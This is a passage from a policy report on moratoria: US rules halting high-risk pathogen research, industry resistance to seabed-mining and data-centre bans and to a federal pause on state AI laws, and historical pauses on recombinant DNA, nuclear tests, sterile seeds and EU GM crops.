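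A ban that depends partly on results can also apply to an experiment already under way. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a listed outcome, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report the result can face the same five-year exclusion.

### Objections and replies

Microbiologists object mainly to the breadth of the 2026 policy. ASM (2026) called the line between the dangerous and potential categories ambiguous, and warned that broad definitions combined with heavy penalties would shut down research the country needs for the next outbreak. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the policy seemed intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases.

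The government replies that some work is too risky whatever its benefits. Bhattacharya made that his first principle in a Wall Street Journal article, which Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes. Officials also believe they have made the rules clearer. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the federal preparedness agency ASPR, describes the result as "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective policies. However, the single standard has three undefined levels of risk, which leave at least as much to judgement as the old rules did.

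Some biosafety advocates blame the microbiologists for the confusion. Biosafety Now's *More ASM propaganda* complains that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) defends gain-of-function research in general when the controversy is only about the dangerous kind. The complaint is partly fair, because defending ordinary genetics does not address worries about pandemic viruses. But the word "dangerous" only helps if people can tell which experiments it covers, and the tuberculosis suspensions suggest that NIH could not always tell in 2025.

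People who support tighter control have also objected to vagueness. When the order came out, Lipsitch backed it cautiously, while other experts called its wording vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, saw promising measures in the order but also a threat to crucial research. Lipsitch told Reardon that the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Advocates of strict control have as much to lose from loose wording as virologists do, because an official who dislikes the research can read the ban widely, while a successor who favours it can find nearly every project merely "potential" and approve it.

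Some critics also object that the restrictions are unnecessary. One expert told Infection Control Today (2026) that existing safeguards already support safe science, and asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said that the government should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Both claims depend on how often laboratories have accidents, and the evidence on this is poor. The Congressional Research Service found that no single body collects reports of laboratory incidents and reporting duties vary between institutions. Without such figures, neither microbiologists nor their critics can show how well the safeguards work.

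Better definitions would not settle the whole dispute. Some critics hold that gain-of-function experiments have never led to a vaccine or drug and that computer models could work as well, while many virologists think the experiments give the best warning of what a virus might become. They would disagree about which experiments to restrict even if they agreed on what every term meant. Vague wording lets both sides accept a text, and they then resume the argument over each project.

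### A funding ban, late

Delayed restrictions are not always abandoned. A suspension that began in May 2025 led to a ban on federal funding, though the ban took effect late. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

The halt probably continued mainly because of how the White House worded the suspension. It would last "at least until" the new policy was complete, so every month of delay prolonged it. If it had expired after 120 days, research could have resumed in September 2025, and supporters of a ban would have had to win the argument again. The flu researchers' 60-day pause and the 2014 funding pause also continued while people waited for rules, but both sets of rules allowed the work to resume after review.

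How much the definition contributed to the delay is less clear. The president had told OSTP to "clearly define the scope of covered research", and the reported disagreements between agencies suggest this was difficult. Yet the seven outcomes of 2026 are almost word for word those of 2025. The drafters extended one from people to animals and plants, and specified that the first includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Much of the extra time may have gone into the new category, the review panel and the rules on foreign research, or the work may simply have been on hold.

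The ban still has a large gap because it covers only federal money. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the private sector does a quarter of US research on human pathogens. The 2025 order gave OSTP 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding and to propose any new laws the strategy needed. In the 2026 policy, the government wrote that stopping all such research would require further legislation, and it left the subject to a working group. Institutions with federal life-science grants must report their privately funded work in these categories, but the government only strongly encourages companies without such grants to set up equivalent oversight. Purely computational research also remains legal unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, though OSTP will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

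Under the new system, researchers and their institutions are initially responsible for identifying potential cases, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. The review panel may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. Researchers have a reason to declare little if they want to avoid months of review, or everything if they fear the five-year exclusion.

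The suspension continued after the policy appeared. NIH told grant holders in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already identified as potential cases would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The government had given itself 90 days to create the review panel. The policy also set two deadlines for guidance. The first, at 120 days, fell on 17 November 2026, and the second, at 180 days, falls in January 2027. Harvard Medical School's list, which includes notices up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. Until the guidance and the panel are both in place, the pause also holds back projects that the finished rules would allow.

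## How companies resist moratoria, from the seabed to data centres

The US government can halt much pathogen research by withholding funding. It cannot stop mining companies and data-centre developers this way, because they raise money from investors. These companies can lobby against a moratorium, warn that they will take jobs elsewhere, or find another authority to license them.

### Why the losers organise

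The standard argument, from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. Suppose a moratorium would cost five companies $100 million each and save ten million households $60 each. The households would gain $600 million in total, more than the $500 million the companies would lose. But a $1 million campaign that cuts the chance of adoption by ten percentage points is worth $10 million to a single company. A letter that raises the chance by one in a million is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to the household that sends it, and if the moratorium is adopted, the household gets its $60 whether or not it wrote.

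The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the argument by asking separately who pays for a policy and who gains from it:

| | A few gain | Many gain |
|---|---|---|
| A few pay | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody has to rouse the public |
| Many pay | Client politics: the few usually get their way quietly | Majoritarian politics: general opinion decides |

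A moratorium on a commercial technology usually falls under what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. He thought such policies could pass. American clean air and car safety laws passed after campaigners and politicians turned neglected harms into public causes. Besides companies, European police forces and gene drive researchers have also organised against proposed moratoria.

The theory explains why a company might lobby against a moratorium, but it doesn't prove that the company did. Even where there is proof of lobbying, the lobbying may not have changed the result.

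### A mining company changes its regulator

Nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the deep Pacific floor in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. Mining them would stir up sediment and damage ecosystems that biologists have barely described. The International Seabed Authority, created by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, governs mining in international waters. It has issued 31 exploration contracts but has never approved commercial mining.

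Palau, Fiji and Samoa formed an alliance for a moratorium on deep-sea mining in 2022. By July 2026, more than 40 governments, including Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom, had taken positions against mining in international waters, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The count comes from a campaign group and combines governments that want a precautionary pause with some that want a ban.

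Forty governments are too few to impose a moratorium. The International Seabed Authority has about 170 members, and without consensus, a decision on a matter of substance needs two thirds of those voting in the Assembly, or about 114 votes if every member votes. Supporters have also struggled to get the Assembly to debate the issue. In 2023 Chile, France and several other states asked it to discuss a general policy on protecting the marine environment, which could have led to a pause. China, which holds exploration contracts, objected to the agenda item, and the Assembly postponed it.

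Yet supporters already had most of what they wanted. There is a de facto moratorium because the Authority's Council has not finished the rules for commercial mining, which can be adopted only by consensus. The need for consensus worked against the gene drive moratorium, but it has helped those who want to halt seabed mining, because companies need the Authority's approval to begin.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, first tried to speed up the Authority's rule-making. The Pacific island state of Nauru sponsors one of its subsidiaries, and in 2019 the company's chief executive addressed the Council from Nauru's seat. In 2021 Nauru invoked a treaty provision that gave the Council two years to complete the rules. The Council missed the 2023 deadline. At its July 2026 meeting it delayed the rules again but extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays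 deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

By then The Metals Company had turned to the US government. The United States never joined the convention, and a US law of 1980 allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to mine in international waters. In March 2025 the company announced that it would use that law. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, and the company's American subsidiary applied five days later. It is unclear whether the company's lobbying produced the order, since the administration had its own reason to want minerals from outside China.

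In August 2026, NOAA published TMC USA's combined application for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit (The Metals Company, *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License*, 2026). It then certified the exploration application, a preliminary finding that lets the process continue. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA broke the law by withholding the application materials, including environmental studies, from public review (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

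Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, writes prematurely that the United States has begun to license commercial recovery. On 9 November, The Metals Company told investors that it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). NOAA had announced no decision as of 5 December. Another company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., cleared an early stage of the same process in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

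A factory owner who escapes a moratorium usually moves the factory, but The Metals Company would still mine in the zone that the International Seabed Authority regulates, using a United States permit instead. Its departure from the Authority's system therefore does nothing to protect that seabed. Sediment would also drift out of the licensed area. Mathlouthi argues that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty, still requires the United States to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining begins.

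Such a duty is hard to enforce against a government that disputes it. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, suggests borrowing from the rules against illegal fishing. The Authority's member states could close their ports to the mining ships and keep the metals out of their markets. This would hurt a company that needed foreign refineries or customers much more than one that could process and sell everything in the United States.

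The Metals Company's threat to leave has not so far led the Authority to adopt mining rules. But it has made a formal moratorium there less valuable, because a vote by the Authority would not bind NOAA.

### Maine's veto

Data centres hold the computers that run AI and other online services. They use large amounts of electricity and often water, and residents fear higher utility bills. By March 2026 MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, had counted 14 bills in 11 US states that would suspend construction statewide. The proposed suspensions ranged from three months in Illinois to four years in Vermont. Minimum project sizes varied even more. Virginia's proposal started at 1 megawatt, while those in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin started at 100, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government.

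Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium on large data centres. The bill, LD 307, originally created only a council to study data centres. The Maine Labor Climate Council, a group of 16 unions, supported that version because it hoped for construction jobs without higher electricity prices. After the public hearing, legislators added a ban, lasting until 1 November 2027, on state and municipal permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more. Twenty megawatts is roughly what 16,000 American homes use.

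Maine's proposed data centre moratorium threatened a $550 million project in Jay, a small town whose paper mill had closed in 2023. The committee handling the bill could not agree whether to exempt projects already under way, so it sent two versions to the House. Preti Flaherty, a law firm representing the developers in Jay and in the city of Sanford, ran social media advertisements in 28 legislators' districts in favour of the version with the exemption. In *Maine lawmakers targeted by social media campaign opposing data center ban*, O'Connor found the campaign in Meta's advertising database under the name Next Century Maine. The firm's senior counsel argued that modest data centres might lower electricity bills by spreading the grid's fixed costs among more customers.

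The advertisements failed, and both chambers passed the bill without the exemption, by 79 to 62 and 21 to 13. One of the targeted representatives had told O'Connor that voters' indifference to data centres would matter more to her than any paid lobbying.

The developers then needed to persuade only the governor, Janet Mills. O'Connor's *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* describes emails from the town that document much of what happened. In March the developer, Tony McDonald, said he had drafted an exemption "at the Governor's request". The day after the bill passed, he asked the town for a letter that would help give Mills "cover" for a veto, which the town quickly sent. A spokesperson for Mills disputed his description and said that asking for local views was standard practice. The state Chamber of Commerce also urged a veto, warning that the bill "would make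 Maine an outlier" (Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*).

Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. She wrote in her veto message that a moratorium was "appropriate" and that she would have signed this one if it had exempted Jay (Maine Governor's Office, 2026). She cited more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent ones and new tax revenue for the town.

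Supporters needed two thirds of each chamber to override her veto. The Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026) records 72 votes in favour and 65 against, when 92 were needed. The original majority of 79 would also have fallen short.

The emails prove that the developer had access and organised support, but not that he changed Mills's mind. Her office was already worried about Jay in late March, she had long lived in the same county, and the town's officials wanted the project for their own reasons. Seth Berry, who runs a ratepayer group that backed the bill, called Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse", according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). His group had helped organise nearly 6,880 letters to officials. Olson's argument implies that such letters should be hard to obtain, so they show that a group with a few committed organisers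 can overcome part of the difficulty Olson describes.

The project has stalled anyway. Sentinel, the company that was to run it, stopped work in June without a public explanation, though McDonald and others partly blamed Maine's political resistance to data centres. In hindsight, an exemption limited to Jay would barely have weakened the moratorium and, if Mills meant what she wrote, would have saved it. But the bill's supporters had some reason to refuse in April. The Republican version was not limited to Jay, and because the law would not take effect until 90 days after the session ended, other developers could have started projects in time to apply for the exemption.

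Maine adopted weaker measures instead of the moratorium. Mills signed a law excluding data centres from the state's business tax incentives (Maine Governor's Office, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). On the day the override failed, she created an advisory council by executive order. In early December a state panel recommended rules that would remove several further incentives developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*). All three main candidates to succeed Mills had said they would have signed the moratorium.

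Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, also vetoed a data-centre bill, arguing that existing rules were enough, and legislators failed to override the veto. ION Analytics counts the bill as a moratorium bill, but Robinson (2026), in *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*, describes it as regulation. One of Scott's deputies later urged Congress to pass similar rules.

Most of the other state bills never reached a governor, and lobbying is only one possible reason. Most bills in American legislatures fail, whatever their subject. In South Dakota, a member of the minority party sponsored one of two proposals, which made it less likely to pass even without organised opposition.

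### New York's pause and the local ones

New York's legislature passed a data centre moratorium on 4 June 2026, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). The bill would suspend certain permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more for one year. Advocates had wanted three years. The Assembly's speaker called the bill a compromise that combined several others (WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026)).

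Construction unions fought the proposed moratorium even though it required developers to use union labour. The state's building trades council, which represents 200,000 workers, opposed any freeze, Newsday reported. The labour requirement would help its members only after building resumed.

On 14 July, before the bill reached her desk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that immediately suspended discretionary state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until officials complete a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026). Hochul expected the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. The order exempts data centres that mainly serve purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education, and it does not affect those that already have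 permits to begin construction.

The first statewide moratorium took effect, but with a threshold two and a half times higher than the one in the legislature's bill. The public record does not establish who obtained the higher threshold. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that as of 2 December the bill had not yet reached Hochul and its supporters were rallying for her signature. If signed, the bill would cover smaller projects than the executive order and be harder to undo, since a governor can revoke an executive order without the legislature.

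Opponents of the pause mostly warned that business would leave. Trump wrote that New York's jobs and taxes would go to "Red States, and some Blue" (WSHU's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026)). The head of a Long Island business association predicted that investment would "locate elsewhere". The plumbers' union told WAMC (2026) that the pause "kills good-paying union jobs". But New York Building Congress' *NY Building Congress, Contractors Decry Data Center Moratorium* (2026) acknowledges that some business organisations embraced the order.

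These warnings are plausible because a developer can choose among many states. Whether relocation defeats the moratorium depends on the moratorium's purpose. Building in Ohio instead of New York helps a New Yorker worried about local electricity bills, but not someone worried about global emissions or AI itself.

Electric utilities also have a motive to oppose a moratorium. Regulators generally let them earn a return on the lines and substations they build, so a very large customer can be profitable. This motive alone is not evidence that any utility has opposed one.

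Industry access is better documented in Pennsylvania. In February 2026 a member of Governor Josh Shapiro's cabinet emailed Amazon's cloud division that the governor would not "ban or even discourage data centers". In March one of Shapiro's deputy chiefs of staff asked Amazon and an industry association to send marked-up drafts of the governor's planned standards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The administration declined to release the earlier comments, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies changed. The February email suggests that Shapiro had ruled out a ban before the companies edited anything.

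Opponents of data centres have had more success at the local level. By August 2026, more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), which cites an estimate that $64 billion in projects has been blocked or delayed. Inside Climate News reported in July that a Maryland county had adopted a two-year moratorium. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban (Route Fifty's *Data center moratoriums gain ground in states and cities* (2026)).

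Wilson's scheme helps to explain this. People who live beside a proposed data centre expect noise, traffic and strain on their water supply. Like the developer, they are a small group with a large stake, and they can punish officials directly. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed all four council members who had approved a data centre, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*. But neighbours may also want the project, as in Jay.

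The total of 100 local moratoria can mislead. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 100 is about a quarter of one per cent of them, but most have never had a large data centre to consider. The share of contested proposals that end in a moratorium would be a better measure, but nobody has published it.

### The industry moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In 2025, well-funded companies failed to get a moratorium on state AI regulation through Congress, which suggests that such companies do not usually decide these disputes. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it in May as part of a large tax and spending bill, but it did not become law.

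OpenAI had publicly asked the federal government in March to relieve AI companies of state rules, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the moratorium. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to adopt it. The companies argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American firms in their competition with China. Anthropic, another large developer, disagreed. Its head, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt when AI was changing so fast.

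The opposition came largely from people who would have lost power. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, signed a letter against the moratorium, and 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors later opposed it too. Child safety groups and musicians joined them. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from the state, wanted to keep that law.

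In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, partly so that it would qualify for a budget bill that needed only a simple majority. At the end of June he and Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Critics pointed out that the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only the Republican Thom Tillis opposed.

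The margin of the vote to delete the moratorium exaggerates how unpopular it was. Cruz himself voted to delete it once he had lost. If the Senate's 47 Democrats and allied independents voted together, they needed only four of the 53 Republicans to remove the provision. When Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters probably concluded that they would lose and had little to gain from voting for a controversial measure.

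The defeat fits Wilson's version of the argument, because both sides were organised, but it contradicts the simpler claim that industry decides the outcome. An attorney general has a staff, a public platform and a direct interest in keeping the power to sue. The ten-year moratorium united scattered concerns about AI by threatening state officials of both parties.

The AI companies also had a harder task in Congress than the moratorium's opponents had in Maine, who needed only the governor's refusal to sign. The companies needed to pass a new law, which could be blocked at any one stage. Money and access are more useful for blocking a change than for making one, so the Senate vote is weak evidence that the same companies would fail to stop a moratorium on their own work.

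Their campaign continued after the vote. Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill late in 2025 and failed again. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to withhold some broadband money from states with laws they considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the states could continue to enforce theirs unless a court stopped them.

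## Moratoria that did take effect

Three nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in 1958, and molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments in 1974. Governments agreed in 2000 to keep sterile seeds out of fields, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for more than five years. Some of these halts took effect despite determined opposition from generals and weapons laboratories that wanted to continue testing, and from seed companies that had products ready to sell.

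### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–1975

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The instructor, Robert Pollack, objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer-causing gene. Mertz gave up the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg at first saw no real danger but agreed to wait because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

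By the summer of 1973, other scientists had moved foreign genes into *E. coli*. Researchers at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, his committee published a letter in the journal *Science* asking scientists to stop this work. Its eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had run the leading experiments and were among the people best placed to continue them.

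Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for careful thought before experiments with other animal DNA. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. To help meet those conditions, they proposed an advisory committee at NIH and an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that the risk was potential, not demonstrated, and that the pause would hold back worthwhile experiments.

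Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar in California, where the scientists decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, matched four levels of containment to four levels of estimated risk. It continued to defer a few experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

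NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Legislators proposed laws, but none passed. NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years as experience showed that the dangers were small.

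Commercial interest in the techniques was more advanced than the scientists' public statements suggested. At Asilomar they said the techniques had no practical application yet, but Stanford had applied for a patent on them in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise them led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. Compliance was harder to maintain once a valuable product was within reach. Yi reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

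Critics have complained that the Asilomar conference left out the public and treated the matter as purely technical. The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree, because they could work on laboratory containment. They may also have had selfish reasons to cooperate. In a study of the conference, Katja Grace considers the risk of legal liability and the prospect of legislation as possible influences, along with the small size of the field.

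### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Public fear of radioactive fallout grew, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Pentagon and the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to continue testing, but President Eisenhower was personally interested in a halt, partly because he thought it would improve his country's image.

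The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958, just after finishing an intense series of nuclear tests, that it would stop testing. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower (1958) complained that the Soviets had added "in small type" that they might resume if the United States carried out its own planned series. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect secret tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations on 31 October, if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all hurried through more tests in the weeks before that date.

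The arrangement was voluntary and nearly collapsed in its first week. On 7 November, Eisenhower said that Soviet tests since the deadline had freed the United States from its offer, but that it would hold back "for the time being" (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). The Soviet tests then stopped. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended the suspension by two months, to 31 December, and the Soviet Union said it would not test until another country did. *Time* noted that whichever country resumed testing first would suffer a propaganda loss.

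That deterrent remained after the promise expired. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any tests in advance. None of the three powers tested for the next twenty months, although no agreed term bound them. France, which had not joined the suspension, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

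The negotiators meanwhile failed to agree on verification. American officials wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or bombs, and Khrushchev feared the inspectors would discover how weak his forces were. New American data suggested, wrongly, that underground tests were much harder to identify than the Geneva scientists had thought. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American spy plane, which ended hopes of a deal at that month's summit. Military leaders on both sides pressed for new tests, and Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy followed two weeks later. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

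The moratorium had lasted 34 months. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where inspectors were not needed. Underground testing remained legal. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Burr and Montford argue that it helped the arms race continue by making underground tests routine.

Resuming was also easy because the moratorium covered only explosions. Eisenhower had said that American laboratories would continue to develop weapons during it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a related weakness in proposals for the United States and China to pause AI together. If both countries comply but computing power continues to grow, a country that later cheats can more quickly reach the level of AI at which development was paused, and the other has less time to respond.

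### Sterile seeds, from 2000

"Terminator" technology makes a crop's seeds sterile, so farmers cannot save them to plant the next year. Treaty negotiators class it among "genetic use restriction technologies". Representatives of 156 governments attended the Convention on Biological Diversity's meeting in Nairobi in May 2000, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–26 May 2000* (2000). The parties to the convention recommended that no government approve field tests of products with these technologies "until appropriate scientific data can justify such testing". They also recommended against commercial use until strictly controlled assessments had been made of the effects on biodiversity, food security and health. The recommendation did not cover indoor research.

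Campaigners were disappointed, and ETC Group (2000) accused a minority of delegates from the North of blocking a ban that most countries wanted. As with gene drives, a consensus rule had produced a milder text than many governments asked for. But under this text governments were still to withhold approval, whereas the 2018 decision on gene drives set out what they should do before a release. *Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (2000), a report in the conservation journal *Oryx*, called the result a moratorium.

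The parties reaffirmed the paragraph at their next meeting, in March 2006. They considered controversial new wording and rejected all of it, according to GMWatch's *COP8 keeps de facto moratorium on Terminator* (2006). The World Rainforest Movement, which wanted an outright ban, reported that Canada and New Zealand tried several more times during the meeting to undo the decision. The consensus rule helps to explain why they failed. It makes a moratorium hard to adopt but also hard to remove, because both require every party's consent.

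No company appears to have sold sterile seeds since, but the decision may be only part of the reason. In October 1999, before governments asked for restraint, Monsanto had promised not to commercialise the technology after a public outcry. It was the best-known developer of genetically modified crops and the most prominent potential seller of sterile seeds. The United States, home to much of the industry, is also not a party to the convention.

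### Genetically modified crops in the EU, 1998–2004

The EU stopped approving genetically modified crops after October 1998, and nobody could market one there without approval. The halt had no founding document. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would work to suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling the products and tracing them through the food chain (Wüger, 2006, *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*). Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, call the halt a political decision to wait for stricter regulation.

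The approval procedure gave this small group considerable power. A company applied to one national authority. If another country objected, the Commission drafted a decision and sent it to a committee of member states and, if necessary, to the Council. Both voted by qualified majority, which then meant 62 of 87 weighted votes. The five countries' votes were

10 (France) + 10 (Italy) + 5 (Greece) + 3 (Denmark) + 2 (Luxembourg) = 30.

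The other ten members had only 57 votes, so they could not approve a crop even if they all agreed.

After three months of deadlock in the Council, the Commission could approve the crop itself, so the five countries could not have maintained the halt alone. But applications stalled at every stage. Officials repeatedly asked companies for more information, and some national authorities withheld their final signature from crops that had passed every other step. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later attributed the halt to the five countries, the Commission or both, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental agreements.

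The United States, Canada and Argentina began the WTO case against the EU in May 2003. The EU denied that a moratorium existed, but in September 2006 the panel found that it had applied one from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delays" in general and for 24 of the 27 products in dispute (USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*). The panel rejected the claim that the moratorium itself broke the rules on scientific risk assessment. It treated the moratorium as a procedural delay, so it did not have to decide whether the crops were safe. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* adds that the EU kept its right to assess risks before approving seeds. The panel was more critical of bans that individual countries had placed on crops the EU had already approved, because those countries lacked adequate risk assessments.

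The ruling came too late to end the halt, since the Commission had resumed approvals in 2004, more than two years before the panel reported. The complaint may have hastened this, but the five countries' stated condition had also been met when the labelling and tracing rules were ready in late 2003. The Council still regularly failed to reach a majority, but the Commission now used its power to decide alone.

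The companies gained little. Lieberman and Zito, in *Contested Frames*, found that genetically modified foods were still not readily available in the EU four years after the ruling. In 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but within weeks it and the EU agreed to suspend the arbitration.

### Comparing the two groups

The table compares these four cases with five moratoria that were rejected, abandoned or left without force. It omits the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding, which took effect but later exempted almost half of the projects it had stopped.

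| Case | Who could proceed | Definition | Profit or benefit | Who had to agree | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Took effect** | | | | | |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small research field | Clear | Some years away | The researchers | Yes: hazards assessed or contained |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three powers, then France | Clear, but hard to verify underground | Immediate, military | Three governments | Yes: a date, later extended |
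| Sterile seeds, 2000 | A few seed companies | Clear | Fairly near | Governments, by consensus | Yes, but vague |
| EU crop approvals, 1998 | A few seed companies | Clear | Immediate | A blocking minority, with the Commission's acquiescence | Yes: labelling and tracing rules |
| **Failed** | | | | | |
| Facial recognition, EU, 2020 | Many police forces and companies | Clear, except for "security" | Immediate | Commission, Parliament and Council | Yes: three to five years |
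| Gene drives, 2016 and 2018 | A few research teams | Clear | Years away | Governments, by consensus | Yes in 2016: safeguards and rules |
| Ocean fertilisation, 2013 | Many possible operators | Clear | Uncertain | Two thirds of the parties, by ratification | No |
| Seabed mining, since 2022 | A few companies | Clear | Near | Two thirds of those voting, without consensus | Differs between supporters |
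| Data centres, Maine, 2026 | Many developers | Clear | Immediate | Both chambers and the governor | Yes: 1 November 2027 |

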